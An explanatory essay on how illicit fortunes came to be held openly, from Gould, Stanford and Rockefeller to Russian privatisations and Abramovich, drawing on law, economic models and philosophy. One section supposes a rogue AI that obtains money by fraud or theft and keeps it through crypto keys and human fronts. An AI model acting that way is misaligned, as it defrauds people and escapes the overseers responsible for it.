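# How illicit fortunes became respectable, from the robber barons to the post-Soviet oligarchs, and whether an AI could do the same

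## What it takes to hold an illicit fortune openly

An illicit fortune is wealth that its owner acquired by crime, or by conduct widely judged improper but never punished. Some owners have kept their fortunes and become respected donors and politicians, while others have lost theirs to rivals, rulers or courts. Conversion here means going from controlling an illicit fortune to holding it openly, with other people's acceptance.

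John D. Rockefeller made his money in the nineteenth-century American oil trade through Standard Oil, a near-monopoly that the Supreme Court ordered broken up in 1911. The order did his fortune no lasting harm. According to *Business & Finance*, in Time, he had built it on kerosene for lamps and lived to see gasoline multiply it. Roman Abramovich grew rich in post-Soviet Russia and is the majority shareholder of the steel and mining group Evraz. Unlike Rockefeller, he had his funds frozen, by the European Union after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An asset freeze bans the use or sale of property without changing who owns it. The General Court of the European Union upheld the measure on 9 September 2026 (*Judgment of the General Court in Case T-358/25*).

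The two cases are less alike than they look. The European judges applied criteria to Abramovich that concern the size of his holdings and the revenue that steel and mining bring to the Russian government, not how he acquired the shares. An owner can lose the free use of a fortune for reasons that have little to do with its origin, which is one reason to break "holding openly" into its parts before asking who succeeds at it.

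### Control, title, counterparties and tolerance

An owner needs four things to hold an illicit fortune openly. The first is control, the practical power to use an asset and keep others away from it, through keys, passwords, guards or an obedient manager. The second is title, a claim to the property that courts will enforce. The third is counterparties, the banks, buyers, insurers and suppliers willing to deal with the owner on ordinary terms. The fourth is political tolerance, which means that people in power are willing to leave the owner alone.

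In a hypothetical case, the director of a state-owned cement works decides who gets cement and at what price, and he skims money from the sales. He controls the works but has no title to it, so he cannot sell it or leave it to his children. He then arranges an auction and keeps other bidders out, so his cousin's company wins and takes title. The director still runs the works and takes the profits, which makes him the beneficial owner (the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or trust), but his position depends on the cousin's loyalty. If the cousin shuts him out, the director can hardly go to court, because he would have to explain the arrangement.

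Suppose instead that the director buys the cousin out and puts the works in his own name. He now has both control and title, and he asks a bank for a loan to replace the kiln. The bank's staff ask where the purchase money came from, dislike the answer and refuse. He owns a plant that he cannot finance and could sell only at a discount. Suppose the bank does lend to him, but then a new governor takes office whose brother also makes cement. Inspectors close the kiln, and a prosecutor reopens the file on the auction, though the director's ownership papers are as valid as they were a month earlier. Under the old governor, he might have run the works for twenty years with no papers at all.

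The four are separate but depend on one another. A bank that doubts the title will not lend, and a title is worth little where judges follow the governor's wishes. Political tolerance is probably the hardest for an owner to hold on to, because other people grant it and can withdraw it. After the 2022 invasion, the Russian state first took foreign companies' assets and then those of Russian businessmen, as The Insider reported in *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о 10-летнем сроке давности*. A court nationalised Moscow's Domodedovo airport in June 2025, and the owners of two well-known snack brands lost their assets to the state the same year. About 800 companies passed to the state in a single year, according to *Госдума приняла закон о десятилетнем сроке давности по сделкам приватизации*, a report by the Russian television channel 5-tv.ru that cites the state property agency and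 puts their combined value at several trillion roubles. Many of the owners who now feared for their property had held it since the 1990s. Such losses are called expropriation, which means an owner's involuntary loss of control to the state, rivals or partners.

### Three grades of illicit origin

Some wealth was acquired through crime, such as theft, fraud, drug sales or a minister's looting of the treasury. A victim or the state then usually has a better claim to it than the holder, who at first has only control of it.

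Ownership is less clear when a fortune comes from bribery or rigged rules. The owner often has papers that look valid because an official with the power to issue them did so, and the dispute is over why the official signed. The invented cement works belongs in this grade, as does the Russian loans-for-shares scheme of 1995–96, in which businessmen lent money to the state and ended up owning the company shares pledged for the loans. Such an owner has a title, but a court might later undo it.

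Some wealth was lawful when its owner acquired it, and people condemned it only afterwards. Rockefeller is the usual example, though he fits imperfectly. In 1871 Standard and a few other Cleveland refineries joined with the railroads to set up the South Improvement Company, and the railroads raised freight rates for oil while giving the partners rebates, as the ABA Journal recounts in *May 15, 1911*. When competitors faltered under the higher costs, Rockefeller bought them. Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the federal statute against monopolies, until 1890. But state laws against anticompetitive conduct already existed, and Pennsylvania cancelled the South Improvement charter early on. Those laws had no effect on Standard. "Lawful at the time" can therefore mean either that no rule existed or that a rule existed and the authorities could not enforce it effectively.

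The grade can also depend on the country and the date. Until 1998 German companies could deduct bribes paid abroad from their taxes, according to *The Rise of Kleptocracy* (Cooley, Heathershaw and Sharman 2018), a study of rulers and officials who loot their own states. Such a bribe was an ordinary business expense in Germany and quite possibly a crime in the country where the official took it. The paper dates the wider change of view to the 1990s, when the belief that corruption was wrong and harmful to development spread quickly and governments began to write it into treaties, among them the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997. An owner who had been respectable in 1990 could therefore have to explain the same contracts in 2005.

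### Laundering money and laundering a name

Money laundering disguises the criminal origin of money so that its holder can spend or invest it openly. *Money Laundering*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes three conventional stages. Placement moves the funds away from direct association with the crime. Layering disguises the trail so that pursuers lose it. Integration makes the money available to the criminal from what seems to be a legitimate source.

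The UN office itself adds that real cases may skip stages, merge them or repeat them. Investigators learned the three stages from tracking drug dealers' cash, and Cassella (2018), in *Toward a new model of money laundering*, finds that the model has little application to most laundering. A fraudster whose victims pay by bank transfer, for example, has no cash to place because his money is in the financial system from the start.

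Laundering hides a defect in the owner's title but doesn't remove it, no matter how many stages are involved. It works by showing counterparties a plausible source of funds, so that they agree to deal. If an investigator traces the money back to the crime ten years later, the owner may again have a fortune he can't hold openly.

Prelec (2022), in *The Magic Wand of Reputation Laundering*, defines reputation laundering by analogy with money laundering, as the effort of kleptocrats to loosen the link between their names and the dirty origin of their money, and to pass for "engaged global citizens". (A kleptocrat is a ruler or official who gets rich by looting the state.) The means include gifts, publicity, lawsuits and useful associations, and the definition also fits owners who never held office. *The Rise of Kleptocracy* contrasts kleptocrats with drug traffickers and terrorists, who hide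 their foreign connections. Kleptocrats want to be seen at galas and on the boards of charities, because a high profile abroad brings friends and some protection if things go wrong at home.

An owner can cite a good reputation in a lawsuit. The Ukrainian businessman Dmytro Firtash gave the University of Cambridge a substantial sum for Ukrainian studies. When he sued the Kyiv Post for libel in Britain over corruption allegations, he relied on his standing as a philanthropist with important British connections and pointed to the Cambridge gift, according to Chatham House, the London research institute. The court dismissed the suit. American prosecutors later charged him with involvement in a scheme to bribe officials in India, which he denies.

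Donors can lose the standing they gain from gifts. Cooley, Prelec and colleagues (2021) observe in *Paying for a World Class Affiliation* that universities may later question even a named building or chair if the donor's reputation suffers or social norms shift against the practices that made him rich. Muammar Gaddafi, then ruler of Libya, and his son Saif controlled a foundation that pledged £1.5 million to the London School of Economics in 2010. Within a year, Libya was in civil war and the school's director had resigned over the connection.

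### How the law can cure or shield a bad title

Unlike money laundering and reputation laundering, four ordinary legal devices can change the legal position of an illicit fortune, and its owner may benefit from them without hiding anything.

The most important legal protection is probably the limitation period, a deadline for bringing a claim to court. Once it has passed, the judge must dismiss even a sound claim. The original taking is still wrongful, but nobody can use that to get the property back. Legislators accept this harsh result partly because evidence decays, and partly because employees, lenders and later buyers have come to rely on the current ownership.

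A recent example is the Russian law on privatisations of state property that Vladimir Putin signed on 10 June 2026. According to *Statute of Limitations for Challenging Privatization Limited to Ten Years*, by the Moscow law firm Lidings, courts must now refuse to return privatised property to the state if ten years have passed since it left public hands. The rule also covers pending cases in which no judgment has yet taken legal force. A time limit already existed on paper, but according to 5-tv.ru, prosecutors counted from the day they discovered a violation, which could be at any time. The law's drafters openly meant it to reassure owners whose privatisations had broken some of the rules.

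The new law has wide exceptions. In October 2024 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that no time limit binds prosecutors who seek to seize assets in anti-corruption cases, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia's Constitutional Court Lifts Statute of Limitations for Anti-Corruption Asset Seizures* (2024), and the new law leaves that ruling in place. It also exempts cases of extremism and terrorism, foreign investment in strategic companies, and the return of church property, according to *Amendments Setting Time Limits for Deprivatization* (2026) by KKMP, another law firm. The ten-year limit therefore protects an owner whose purchase counts as a flawed privatisation but not one whose purchase counts as corrupt, so much depends on which of the two the prosecutor can establish. Even the first kind of owner may not be safe, since KKMP's Dmitry Raev points to two cases in which courts treated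 the limitation defence itself as bad-faith conduct and refused to apply it. He thinks attempts to defeat the defence in this way may continue.

Good-faith purchase rules protect the buyer of an illicit asset rather than the seller. In many legal systems, a buyer who pays a fair price may keep what he bought if he neither knew nor should have known that the seller had no right to sell it. The rules vary a great deal by country and type of property, and a buyer of stolen goods is often less protected than someone who accepts stolen money in good faith. If the cement director sells the works to a pension fund that had no reason for suspicion, the fund's ownership may well be secure, but the people he wronged can still pursue him for the proceeds.

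The Russian law grew out of presidential instructions to protect good-faith acquirers, as Interfax reported in *Президент РФ подписал закон о 10-летнем сроке давности по делам о приватизации*, but the economy ministry deliberately left good faith out of the test. According to Kommersant's *Приватизации назначили срок*, the minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, argued that a good-faith condition would look selective to business, and that today's idea of good faith plainly differs from that of thirty years ago. The ten-year limit therefore protects buyers whether or not they acted in good faith, unless an exception applies.

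Inheritance alone does not make a fortune clean, and heirs are usually worse placed than buyers because they paid nothing. This matters because the participants in the 1990s privatisations are now mostly in their sixties and seventies. Russia's prosecutor general, Alexander Gutsan, told a meeting in Minsk in September 2026 that seizing the assets of people implicated in corruption from their heirs was just and consistent with the spirit of the law, as Meduza reported in *Inherited property from a corrupt official in Russia* (2026).

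An amnesty is an act by which a state gives up punishment for a whole class of people or offences, sometimes on condition that they declare their assets or pay tax on them. A pardon does the same for a named person. Both mainly protect against criminal punishment. Whether they also settle who owns the property depends on their wording and on the country, and the victims of a pardoned swindler may still be able to sue him. Both are a formal kind of political tolerance, since politicians grant them. They are more secure than a governor's friendship because they are in writing, though a successor may interpret them narrowly.

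### The same question for an AI, and the problem of evidence

Suppose that a rogue AI, meaning a system acting outside the control of the people legally responsible for it, obtained money by fraud or theft and tried to hold it openly. Control might be the easy part, since anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency holding can move it without asking a bank or a judge. Title looks harder, because an owner ordinarily needs legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Counterparties and political tolerance would depend on what people accepted once they knew they were dealing with an AI. The system might use a human or a company as a front, but someone else would then be the owner on paper, as with the cement director before he bought out his cousin, and the arrangement would last only as long as that owner cooperated.

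The evidence on how to hold an illicit fortune openly comes mainly from human history, and the record is skewed. Rockefeller is easy to remember because a large foundation bears his name, while a speculator of the same period who cheated his partners, lost the proceeds and died in a boarding house has no foundation and hardly anyone writes his biography. Someone who counts only the remembered fortunes will therefore conclude that making an illicit fortune respectable was easier than it was. Secrecy also distorts the record. Chatham House warns that public examples of reputation laundering are rare and that the practice could not exist if it were entirely visible, so the most complete successes may be people nobody has suspected. Court and sanctions files have the opposite bias, because they start from owners whom a state has already decided to pursue.

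It helps to use several kinds of evidence because each has different weaknesses. A case history can show how one family came to hold an illicit fortune openly, and in what order it took the steps, but not how many others tried. Counting them requires a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every company sold in a given round of auctions, with its owners traced year by year whether or not they prospered. A donor who is popular after giving away a hospital might have become popular anyway. Researchers can better estimate the gift's effect by telling some randomly chosen people about it and comparing their opinion of him with that of people who weren't told.

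## When dubious property becomes secure, in economic theory

At the end of 1991 the Russian state owned nearly all the country's industry, and Russia had few of the institutions that protect private owners. The reformers privatised first and expected proper courts and regulators to come later. By July 1994 they had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises, about 70% of Russian industry, into joint-stock companies (Hoff and Stiglitz, *After the Big Bang?*, 2004). The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out the reasoning in 1998: privatisation creates owners, the owners lobby the government for these institutions, and the institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around".

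Economists often call this expectation Coasian, after Ronald Coase. His theorem holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until each asset belongs to whoever can use it most productively, regardless of who owned it first. On that view, the rigged auction in which the cement director's cousin won the works was unfair but did no lasting economic harm. The director will either run the works well or sell it to someone who can, and whoever owns it in the end will want honest judges. The political scientist Timothy Frye later used surveys in Russia to test whether the origin of property matters as little as this implies.

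### What a risk of loss does to an asset

To illustrate the Coasian case, suppose the cement works pays its owner 1 million a year indefinitely, and he could earn 10% a year elsewhere without risk. The works then has a present value to him of 1 million / 0.10 = 10 million, because 10 million invested elsewhere would also bring in 1 million a year.

Now suppose that every year there is a 5% chance that he loses the works for good. He needs a return of 15% to hold on to it, 10% to match what he could earn elsewhere and 5% to make up for the expected loss. The present value falls to 1/(0.10 + 0.05), or about 6.7 million. If the yearly risk is 20%, it falls to 3.3 million. (The formula is exact if he collects each year's payment before he finds out whether he has lost the works.)

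Suppose he can also build a second kiln for 8 million, which would bring in another 1 million a year. Or he can strip the works and get 5 million at once by selling the machinery, moving the cash out through a friendly company and leaving the shell to its creditors.

| Yearly risk of loss | Present value of 1 million a year | Build the kiln for 8 million? | Strip the works for 5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
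| 0% | 10 million | Yes | No |
| 5% | 6.7 million | No | No |
| 20% | 3.3 million | No | Yes |

The new kiln is worth building only if the yearly risk is below 2.5%, and stripping pays only if the risk is above 10%. Between those two figures, the owner keeps the old kiln running and invests nothing more.

Stripping also pays only if he can put the proceeds somewhere safe. If he had to reinvest the 5 million at home, at the same 10% and 20% risk of loss, it would be worth only 1.7 million to him, and he would do better to keep the works. This is one reason so much money left Russia. FPRI's *Even Thieves Need a Safe* (2021) attributes the capital flight to an elite that could not know whether the regime would someday seize its property, and so moved its wealth to countries whose law would protect it.

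A reform that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would double the value of the works. An owner should be willing to pay a good deal for such a reform, whether he bought the works or stole them. Economists who doubt the Coasian view accept this arithmetic, but they point to owners who have already stripped their firms, who gain from other people's insecurity, or whose profits would fall if everyone's property became secure.

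### Build or strip

Hoff and Stiglitz set up their model to favour the Coasian view. The country starts with no rule of law. No owner is strong enough to buy protection or capture the state, but owners can bring in the rule of law by voting for it together. In the model, the rule of law means that the state does not confiscate investors' returns, controlling shareholders cannot siphon money away from small ones, and courts enforce contracts.

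Each owner decides whether to build up his firm or strip its assets. Owners who are better at stripping are worse at building. The rule of law raises the return to building, because a builder needs contracts and has to wait for his money. It does nothing for an owner who strips his firm, and may get in his way. So only the owners who build support the rule of law. The more owners strip, the less likely the rule of law becomes, which lowers the expected return to building and leads still more owners to strip.

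In their worked example, building is worth 1 under the rule of law and 1/4 without it. Stripping is worth between 0 and 1, depending on the owner's talent for it, and owners are spread evenly over that range. If a fraction *x* of owners do not support the rule of law, the chance of getting it is (1 − *x*)². When everyone expects everyone else to build, *x* is zero, the rule of law is certain, and building is worth 1, so nobody has a reason to strip.

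But a small doubt is enough to undo this outcome. Suppose owners come to expect that 10% of them will strip. The chance of the rule of law drops to 0.81 and the expected value of building to about 0.86, so the 14% of owners who can get more than that by stripping will strip. Once owners expect 14%, the share who strip rises to 20%, then to 27%, and it keeps rising until it reaches two-thirds, where the chance of the rule of law is one in nine. Every owner would be better off building under the rule of law than stripping without it, but no single owner can improve the outcome by changing his own plans.

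With other numbers, the model has two stable outcomes, one in which most owners build and one in which most strip. Two countries with the same laws on paper and the same kinds of owners could then reach different outcomes because their people had different expectations.

How people acquired their property affects those expectations. Hoff and Stiglitz argue that corrupt privatisation confirmed people's low opinion of how their society worked and made the rule of law seem less likely. It also put firms in the hands of crooked managers and criminals, who were probably better at stripping assets than building businesses. If some people in the model would support the rule of law whatever their private interest, their presence raises total support by more than their own number, and their absence lowers it by more than that number. The Coasian view leaves this effect out. A rigged auction makes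 the winner's title doubtful and also makes building less worthwhile for owners who acquired their firms honestly.

Open borders for capital make asset stripping more attractive too, because an owner who strips assets can exploit weak law at home and rely on strong law abroad to protect what he took. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15–20 billion a year from 1995 to 2001, about 5% of national income. Natural resources probably have the same effect, since an owner can pump oil and sell it abroad without building much. Observers at the time asked why anyone would steal Gazprom, the Russian gas producer, when he could make billions from running it. Hoff and Stiglitz answer that he could not count on those billions unless he expected courts to respect his ownership in later years.

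Hoff and Stiglitz's evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. In a 1999 survey, about three-quarters of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights. The share of firms without this trust averaged 68% in the three countries most dependent on fuel and mineral exports and 40% in the six least dependent. They caution that 14 countries are too few for firm conclusions, and that weak law could cause the dependence, since manufacturers need reliable contracts more than miners do.

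Scholars also disagree about whether Russia was unusual. Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2003 that its corruption and weak investor protection were typical of middle-income democracies, and of the United States in parts of the nineteenth century. Hoff and Stiglitz reply that legal historians describe nineteenth-century American courts as far more dependable, citing Lawrence Friedman, who called the period a golden age of contract law. If they are right, an American railroad promoter who had cheated his way to a fortune could expect the courts to enforce his contracts afterwards, while a Russian oil owner a century later could not.

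### Why a rich owner might prefer weak courts

Hoff and Stiglitz assume that no owner can buy his own protection. The Russian economist Konstantin Sonin drops that assumption in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (2002). In his model, everyone who does business must spend something on private protection, which may mean guards, lawyers or a friendly official. Each owner divides his wealth between consumption, productive capital and protection, and nobody can borrow.

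In this model, owners can also use their private protection to take capital from one another when public protection is weak. Each owner's share of the total depends on his productive investment multiplied by a measure of his protection. A rich owner spends more on both, so his advantage compounds.

In an invented example, one owner has wealth of 10 and ninety others have 1 each. With full public protection, and if owners care equally about present and future income, everyone puts half of his wealth into production. The rich owner then has 5 of the 50 units of productive capital. With weak protection (in Sonin's notation θ = 1, where θ = 0 means full protection), everyone puts a third into production and a third into protection. Total productive capital drops to 33, but the rich owner's claim is now a hundred times that of each small owner, so he ends up with about 17.5 units and they have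 less than 0.2 each, down from 0.5. He has less to consume at the start but is still better off by the model's measure of welfare, while the rest of the economy is much poorer.

Sonin derives a wealth threshold from this. Owners below it want full protection for property, while owners above it want less protection the richer they are. Property becomes secure if someone of ordinary wealth has the deciding say, but if the political system strongly favours the rich, the country can get permanently stuck with high inequality, slow growth and weak courts. Sonin has explained to general readers that the rich don't need independent courts or efficient bureaucrats because they can already bend existing institutions their way.

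*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky 2005) reports that some observers saw the oligarchs differently, as the only available counterweight to a predatory bureaucracy and the one group able and willing to lobby for market institutions. The two views may describe the same owner at different times. During the 1997 fight over the telecommunications holding Svyazinvest, the business group UNEXIM announced that it was struggling for the rule of law. Sonin quotes Stiglitz as observing that the oligarchs demanded the rule of law only as their special influence on Russia's rulers waned.

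That remark points to a weakness in Sonin's model, which has no ruler who might turn on the rich. Sonin does note that the winners still have to protect themselves from each other. But an official who sells protection to the cement director can sell it to the director's rival next year, and the director can't rely on the courts because he helped keep them weak.

### Property that lasts as long as political favour

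If secure property would double the value of every factory in a country, the owners could in principle pay the ruler to provide it, and everyone would gain. FREE Policy Briefs, a series on the economics of transition countries, explains why such bargains fail and there is, as economists put it, no political Coase theorem. A ruling elite that allows reform loses both its power to expropriate others and its protection against expropriation. The owners could promise to leave the former rulers in peace, but nobody could enforce the promise later.

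*A macroeconomic model of Russian transition* (Braguinsky and Myerson, 2007) starts from a country where no such bargain exists. Only members of a small, politically connected elite can own local capital, and each member runs a given risk of losing it. *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (Braguinsky, 2009) describes how such an elite holds together. Its members trust one another because anyone who seems to have broken the group's terms loses his standing and, with it, his property. Public office is valuable because it gives the holder a chance to expropriate somebody. Legal title is therefore not enough to secure property without political support.

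In Braguinsky and Myerson's model, the elite begins with plenty of local factories and hardly any safe deposits abroad. To insure themselves, its members send money out of the country even while their own firms are desperately short of cash, and the economy sinks. Once they have enough abroad, they start to invest at home again and the economy recovers, though money keeps flowing out. This matches the Russian decline of the 1990s and the later recovery, but Braguinsky and Myerson built the model after both had happened, so the match is a weaker test than a forecast would have been. In their account, the country could have avoided the decline by letting foreigners own some of the capital. But the oligarchs may be unable to commit to such a reform, and foreigners would be unlikely to buy factories from people who could take them back.

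In their companion paper, *Capital and growth with oligarchic property rights*, Braguinsky and Myerson (2007) find that reforms which make property safer can leave the oligarchs worse off. Lower risk leads all of them to invest more at home, and wages rise as they compete for the same workers. In the cement example, cutting the yearly risk from 20% to 5% doubles the value of the works only if it still pays 1 million a year. If higher wages reduce the payment to 0.5 million, the works is worth 0.5/0.15, or 3.3 million, the same as before the reform. An owner who already has money in a foreign bank also has less need of the reform. The finding holds for the parameter values Braguinsky and Myerson consider realistic, but not for all values. One of the most important parameters is the risk itself, which Braguinsky later measured at an average of 5% a year among leading Russian businessmen.

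In this model an owner's security depends on his standing with whoever holds power, not on whether he acquired his property legally. An illicit origin probably still matters once he falls out of favour, because prosecutors can then build a case without inventing an offence. The exception for anti-corruption cases in the Russian law of 2026 leaves owners of privatised companies partly in this position.

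The models differ on which owners will support the rule of law. If Hoff and Stiglitz are right, support should spread among owners of every size once they believe that others will build up their assets. In Sonin's model, small and middling owners support it and the richest oppose it. In Braguinsky and Myerson's model, even owners who fear expropriation may resist a general reform, and those close to a ruler should be in the most danger when that ruler is replaced.

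### Whether an unjust title can become just

All of these models are about whether an owner will keep his property. He might keep it securely for fifty years without having any right to it, and philosophers disagree about whether the passage of time can give him that right.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), held that the justice of a holding depends on its history. A person is entitled to what he acquired justly from nature, or received by voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it. If property was stolen at any point, later sales do not make the holding just, even if the buyers were honest. Nozick therefore needed a principle of rectification, which calls for estimating what would have happened without the injustice and moving present holdings towards that result. Although he defended a minimal state, he allowed that past injustices might be so great as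 to require a more extensive state for a time to put them right.

He left the details of rectification open, and they are hard to work out. An honest bidder might have won the cement works if the auction had not been rigged, and he might then have run it well or gone bankrupt within a year. In Russia, the chain of disputed ownership also goes back well before the 1990s, because the Soviet state had taken property from earlier owners, some of whom had doubtful titles.

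In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which deals mainly with land that settlers took from indigenous peoples, Jeremy Waldron argued against full rectification partly because it is uncertain what would have happened without the injustice. He also argued that what people are entitled to depends on circumstances. Suppose that several groups on a dry plain each have a water hole, and one group unjustly seizes a share of another's. Later a drought dries up every other hole, and justice now requires the owners of the remaining one to share it with everyone. The intruders would by then have a right to use that water even if they had never seized any. Changed circumstances have superseded the injustice, and expelling the intruders would be a new wrong. Waldron adds that a claim based on the property's place in its owner's life can fade with time, because people who have lost something eventually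 build their lives around other things.

Waldron's argument does less to reward a wrongdoer for holding on than it may seem to, because an old injustice is superseded only if justice would now support the present distribution, given everyone's needs. Families who have lived for thirty years in flats on wrongly taken land might well meet that condition. A man who obtained a nickel mine through a rigged auction, and whose former fellow citizens are still poor, would find it much harder to meet. A limitation period makes no such distinction and can protect both the families and the mine owner after ten years.

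## Case histories of the American railroad and oil fortunes

In the 1868 fight over the Erie Railroad, New York judges issued orders for whichever side they favoured, and legislators took money for their votes. Jay Gould, one of the men responsible, died very rich. Hoff and Stiglitz relied on Lawrence Friedman's good opinion of American courts when they contrasted Russia with nineteenth-century America, and the Erie case fits that contrast badly.

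### Jay Gould and the Erie

Cornelius Vanderbilt already controlled the main competing railroads out of New York City and was buying Erie shares to get control of that line too. To stop him, three of the Erie's directors, Gould, James Fisk and the treasurer Daniel Drew, kept creating new shares and selling them to him. A judge friendly to Vanderbilt ordered Gould's arrest, and Gould fled across the Hudson to Jersey City. He then took a suitcase of cash to Albany, the state capital. The Museum of Political Corruption's *A Suitcase Filled with Cash* puts its contents at about $7 million in today's money. The legislature passed a bill that retroactively made the new shares lawful, and Gould paid off the judge as well. The bill fixed a defect in legal ownership, as the Russian law of 2026 does for some flawed privatisations, but Gould got it passed by bribing legislators.

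Financial History (2026) recounts that Vanderbilt gave up in return for a large cash payment for the illegally issued shares, and that Drew lost his post as treasurer. The Erie made the payment, so in effect its other shareholders paid for the settlement. By the autumn of 1868 Gould controlled the Erie, which was short of money, and the next year he and Fisk tried to save it by seizing a smaller line, the Albany and Susquehanna. They failed, after a fight that involved bribery and forged documents, and in which someone buried the share subscription books in a cemetery so that nobody could complete a sale.

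The public knew most of this almost at once. Charles Francis Adams Jr., a grandson of one president and great-grandson of another, published an exposé, *A Chapter of Erie*, in 1869. Shareholders forced Gould out of the Erie in 1872, and he handed back some property to settle the company's claims against him. But he still had capital and people who would trade with him, and he went on to control the Union Pacific railroad, the Western Union telegraph company and New York's elevated railways. Adams became president of the Union Pacific in 1884, and Gould pushed him out in 1890.

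When Gould died in 1892, he left about $72 million to his children. His daughter Helen later paid for a library at New York University in his memory, and it still carries the family name, but most people who remember Gould remember him as a swindler. He held his fortune openly for twenty years without becoming respectable, apparently needing only brokers to execute his orders and courts to recognise his shares.

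### Leland Stanford and the Central Pacific

Leland Stanford was president of the Central Pacific, the company that built the western part of the first transcontinental railroad. He was also governor of California for two years and signed measures that gave the railroad public money. He and his three main partners hired a construction firm they owned to build much of the line, so they were on both sides of the contract that set the price. Money the railroad had raised with federal help became their profit as builders. The firm's books had disappeared by the time federal investigators wanted them.

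In 1887 a federal commission asked Stanford whether the company had paid to influence legislation, and he refused to answer. Justice Stephen Field of the Supreme Court, sitting in a lower court in California, ruled that he did not have to. Field was a friend of Stanford's, and two years earlier Stanford had named him a trustee of the university he was founding in memory of his only child. Stanford was a United States senator by then and remained one until he died in 1893.

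The serious threat to Stanford's fortune came after his death. The Central Pacific had received thirty-year government bonds to help it build, and it had to repay the principal and interest. The government told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, that the company was insolvent and would still owe more than $60 million, unsecured. California law made each shareholder in a railroad liable for its debts in proportion to his shares. The government therefore sued Stanford's estate for $15,237,000 on 15 March 1895, Judge Gilbert recorded in *United States v. Stanford*. While the claim was unresolved, the university lived largely on the allowance that the probate court gave his widow, Jane.

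The U.S. Supreme Court ended the matter on 2 March 1896 in *United States v. Stanford*. Justice Harlan based his opinion on the terms Congress had set when it lent the money. Congress had taken a mortgage on the railroad, and in 1864 it even let private lenders be repaid first, but none of its acts made shareholders personally liable. Shareholders in the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of the line under the same acts, owed nothing, and Harlan could not believe that Congress meant to treat the California investors more harshly. Personal liability might also have deterred the private investors whose money Congress badly wanted during the Civil War. The court left open whether ordinary creditors could pursue the shareholders under California law.

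The estate won because of how Congress had drafted a loan in the 1860s. The government hadn't alleged in this suit that Stanford acquired his shares dishonestly, and the judges never examined the construction contracts. In 1899 the company agreed to pay the government nearly $59 million, and it cleared the debt within ten years. Meanwhile, Jane Stanford sold her railroad holdings and gave the university about $11 million. The Stanfords had no surviving child, so most of the fortune went to the university, which bears the family's name.

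### Rockefeller, the rebates and the break-up

Under Rockefeller's South Improvement scheme of 1871–72, the railroads were to pay members a "drawback" on every barrel their competitors shipped, which angered oilmen more than the scheme's rebates did. The scheme collapsed within months, but Standard continued to get secret rebates from railroads. No federal statute forbade such rebates until 1887.

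Ida Tarbell published the fullest account of these dealings thirty years after they took place, in a history of Standard Oil that ran in McClure's Magazine from 1902 to 1904. Tarbell, whose father had been an independent producer in the Pennsylvania oil region, used court records, testimony to legislators and interviews with one of the company's executives. She admired Standard's efficiency but thought it had never competed fairly. In 1907 a federal judge fined a Standard subsidiary $29 million for taking rebates, but an appeals court threw out the fine the next year.

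The Supreme Court's 1911 order to break up Standard Oil hardly touched Rockefeller's wealth. Standard Oil of New Jersey, the holding company, had to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to what they held. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he ended up with about a quarter of each piece. The court treated the combination as the wrong and ended it, but nobody had to give back earlier profits, as an owner does when a state confiscates the proceeds of a crime. The largest pieces became ExxonMobil, Chevron and part of BP, according to the Capital Research Center (2016), an American think tank. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913* estimates his fortune at roughly a billion dollars by 1913.

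By then he had given away a great deal and had found that some people objected to taking it.

### The quarrel over "tainted money"

In March 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, the missionary society of the Congregational churches, announced that Rockefeller had given it $100,000. The money was for schools and colleges in Japan, Turkey, Bulgaria, India and Ceylon, and for publishing in Turkey. He was a Baptist, and his religious giving had until then gone only to Baptist causes. *Faith in Money* (Libson, 2016) found that within days dozens of Congregational ministers had denounced their denomination for accepting the gift. A group from New England protested that Standard Oil stood before the public under "repeated and recent formidable indictments", according to *Tainted Money* (1905), an article in the newspaper The Commoner.

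Their leading voice was Washington Gladden, a pastor in Columbus, Ohio, and the elected moderator of the denomination's national council. *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes* (Conley, 1969) reconstructs the dispute from Gladden's papers and the press. Gladden told his congregation that accepting the money would earn the contempt of millions of honest people. He went further in the Congregationalist, the denomination's newspaper, arguing that the money did not rightfully belong to Rockefeller.

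The board and others defended the gift. A subcommittee of the board declared that "before gifts are received the responsibility is not ours". The minister and social reformer Graham Taylor argued that a gift could be separated from the person who had acquired the money. The Outlook, a religious paper with 100,000 subscribers, warned that rich people would stop giving if a gift exposed their whole lives to investigation. An anonymous letter writer thought it better for missionaries to have the money than for Rockefeller to keep it for worse purposes. *How a 1905 debate about tainted Rockefeller money is a reminder of ethical dilemmas today*, in The Conversation, describes these replies. The board also made the legal argument that trustees who have accepted a gift have no power to return it.

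The board's agent had pursued Rockefeller for about two years, though Gladden had assumed that Rockefeller approached the board. The board accepted the gift on 14 February but didn't announce it for a month, by which time it had spent or distributed about half. Its secretary, James Barton, at first seemed to deny that anyone had asked for the money. In April he admitted that the board had asked, and said the press had misquoted him. Rockefeller may have wanted the churches' good opinion, but in this case the missionary society was in debt and sought his money.

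Gladden then changed his argument. At the board's annual meeting in Seattle on 15 September, he moved that its officers should not solicit or invite gifts from people whose gains were generally believed to come from methods "morally indefensible or socially injurious". *Will Not Refuse Tainted Money* (1905), a Portland newspaper report, prints the text of his speech, which mostly concerns association. Anyone could put money on the collection plate unasked, and a rich man could give secretly without difficulty. But a gift that the board accepted publicly, from the giver's own hands, could not be separated from his character. Gladden added that the board's officers already would not ask professional gamblers or liquor sellers for money, even if they had perfect legal title to it. The board's committee had called inquiries into the source of gifts neither justifiable nor practical. Gladden replied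 that officers could at least find out the reputation of the people they approached.

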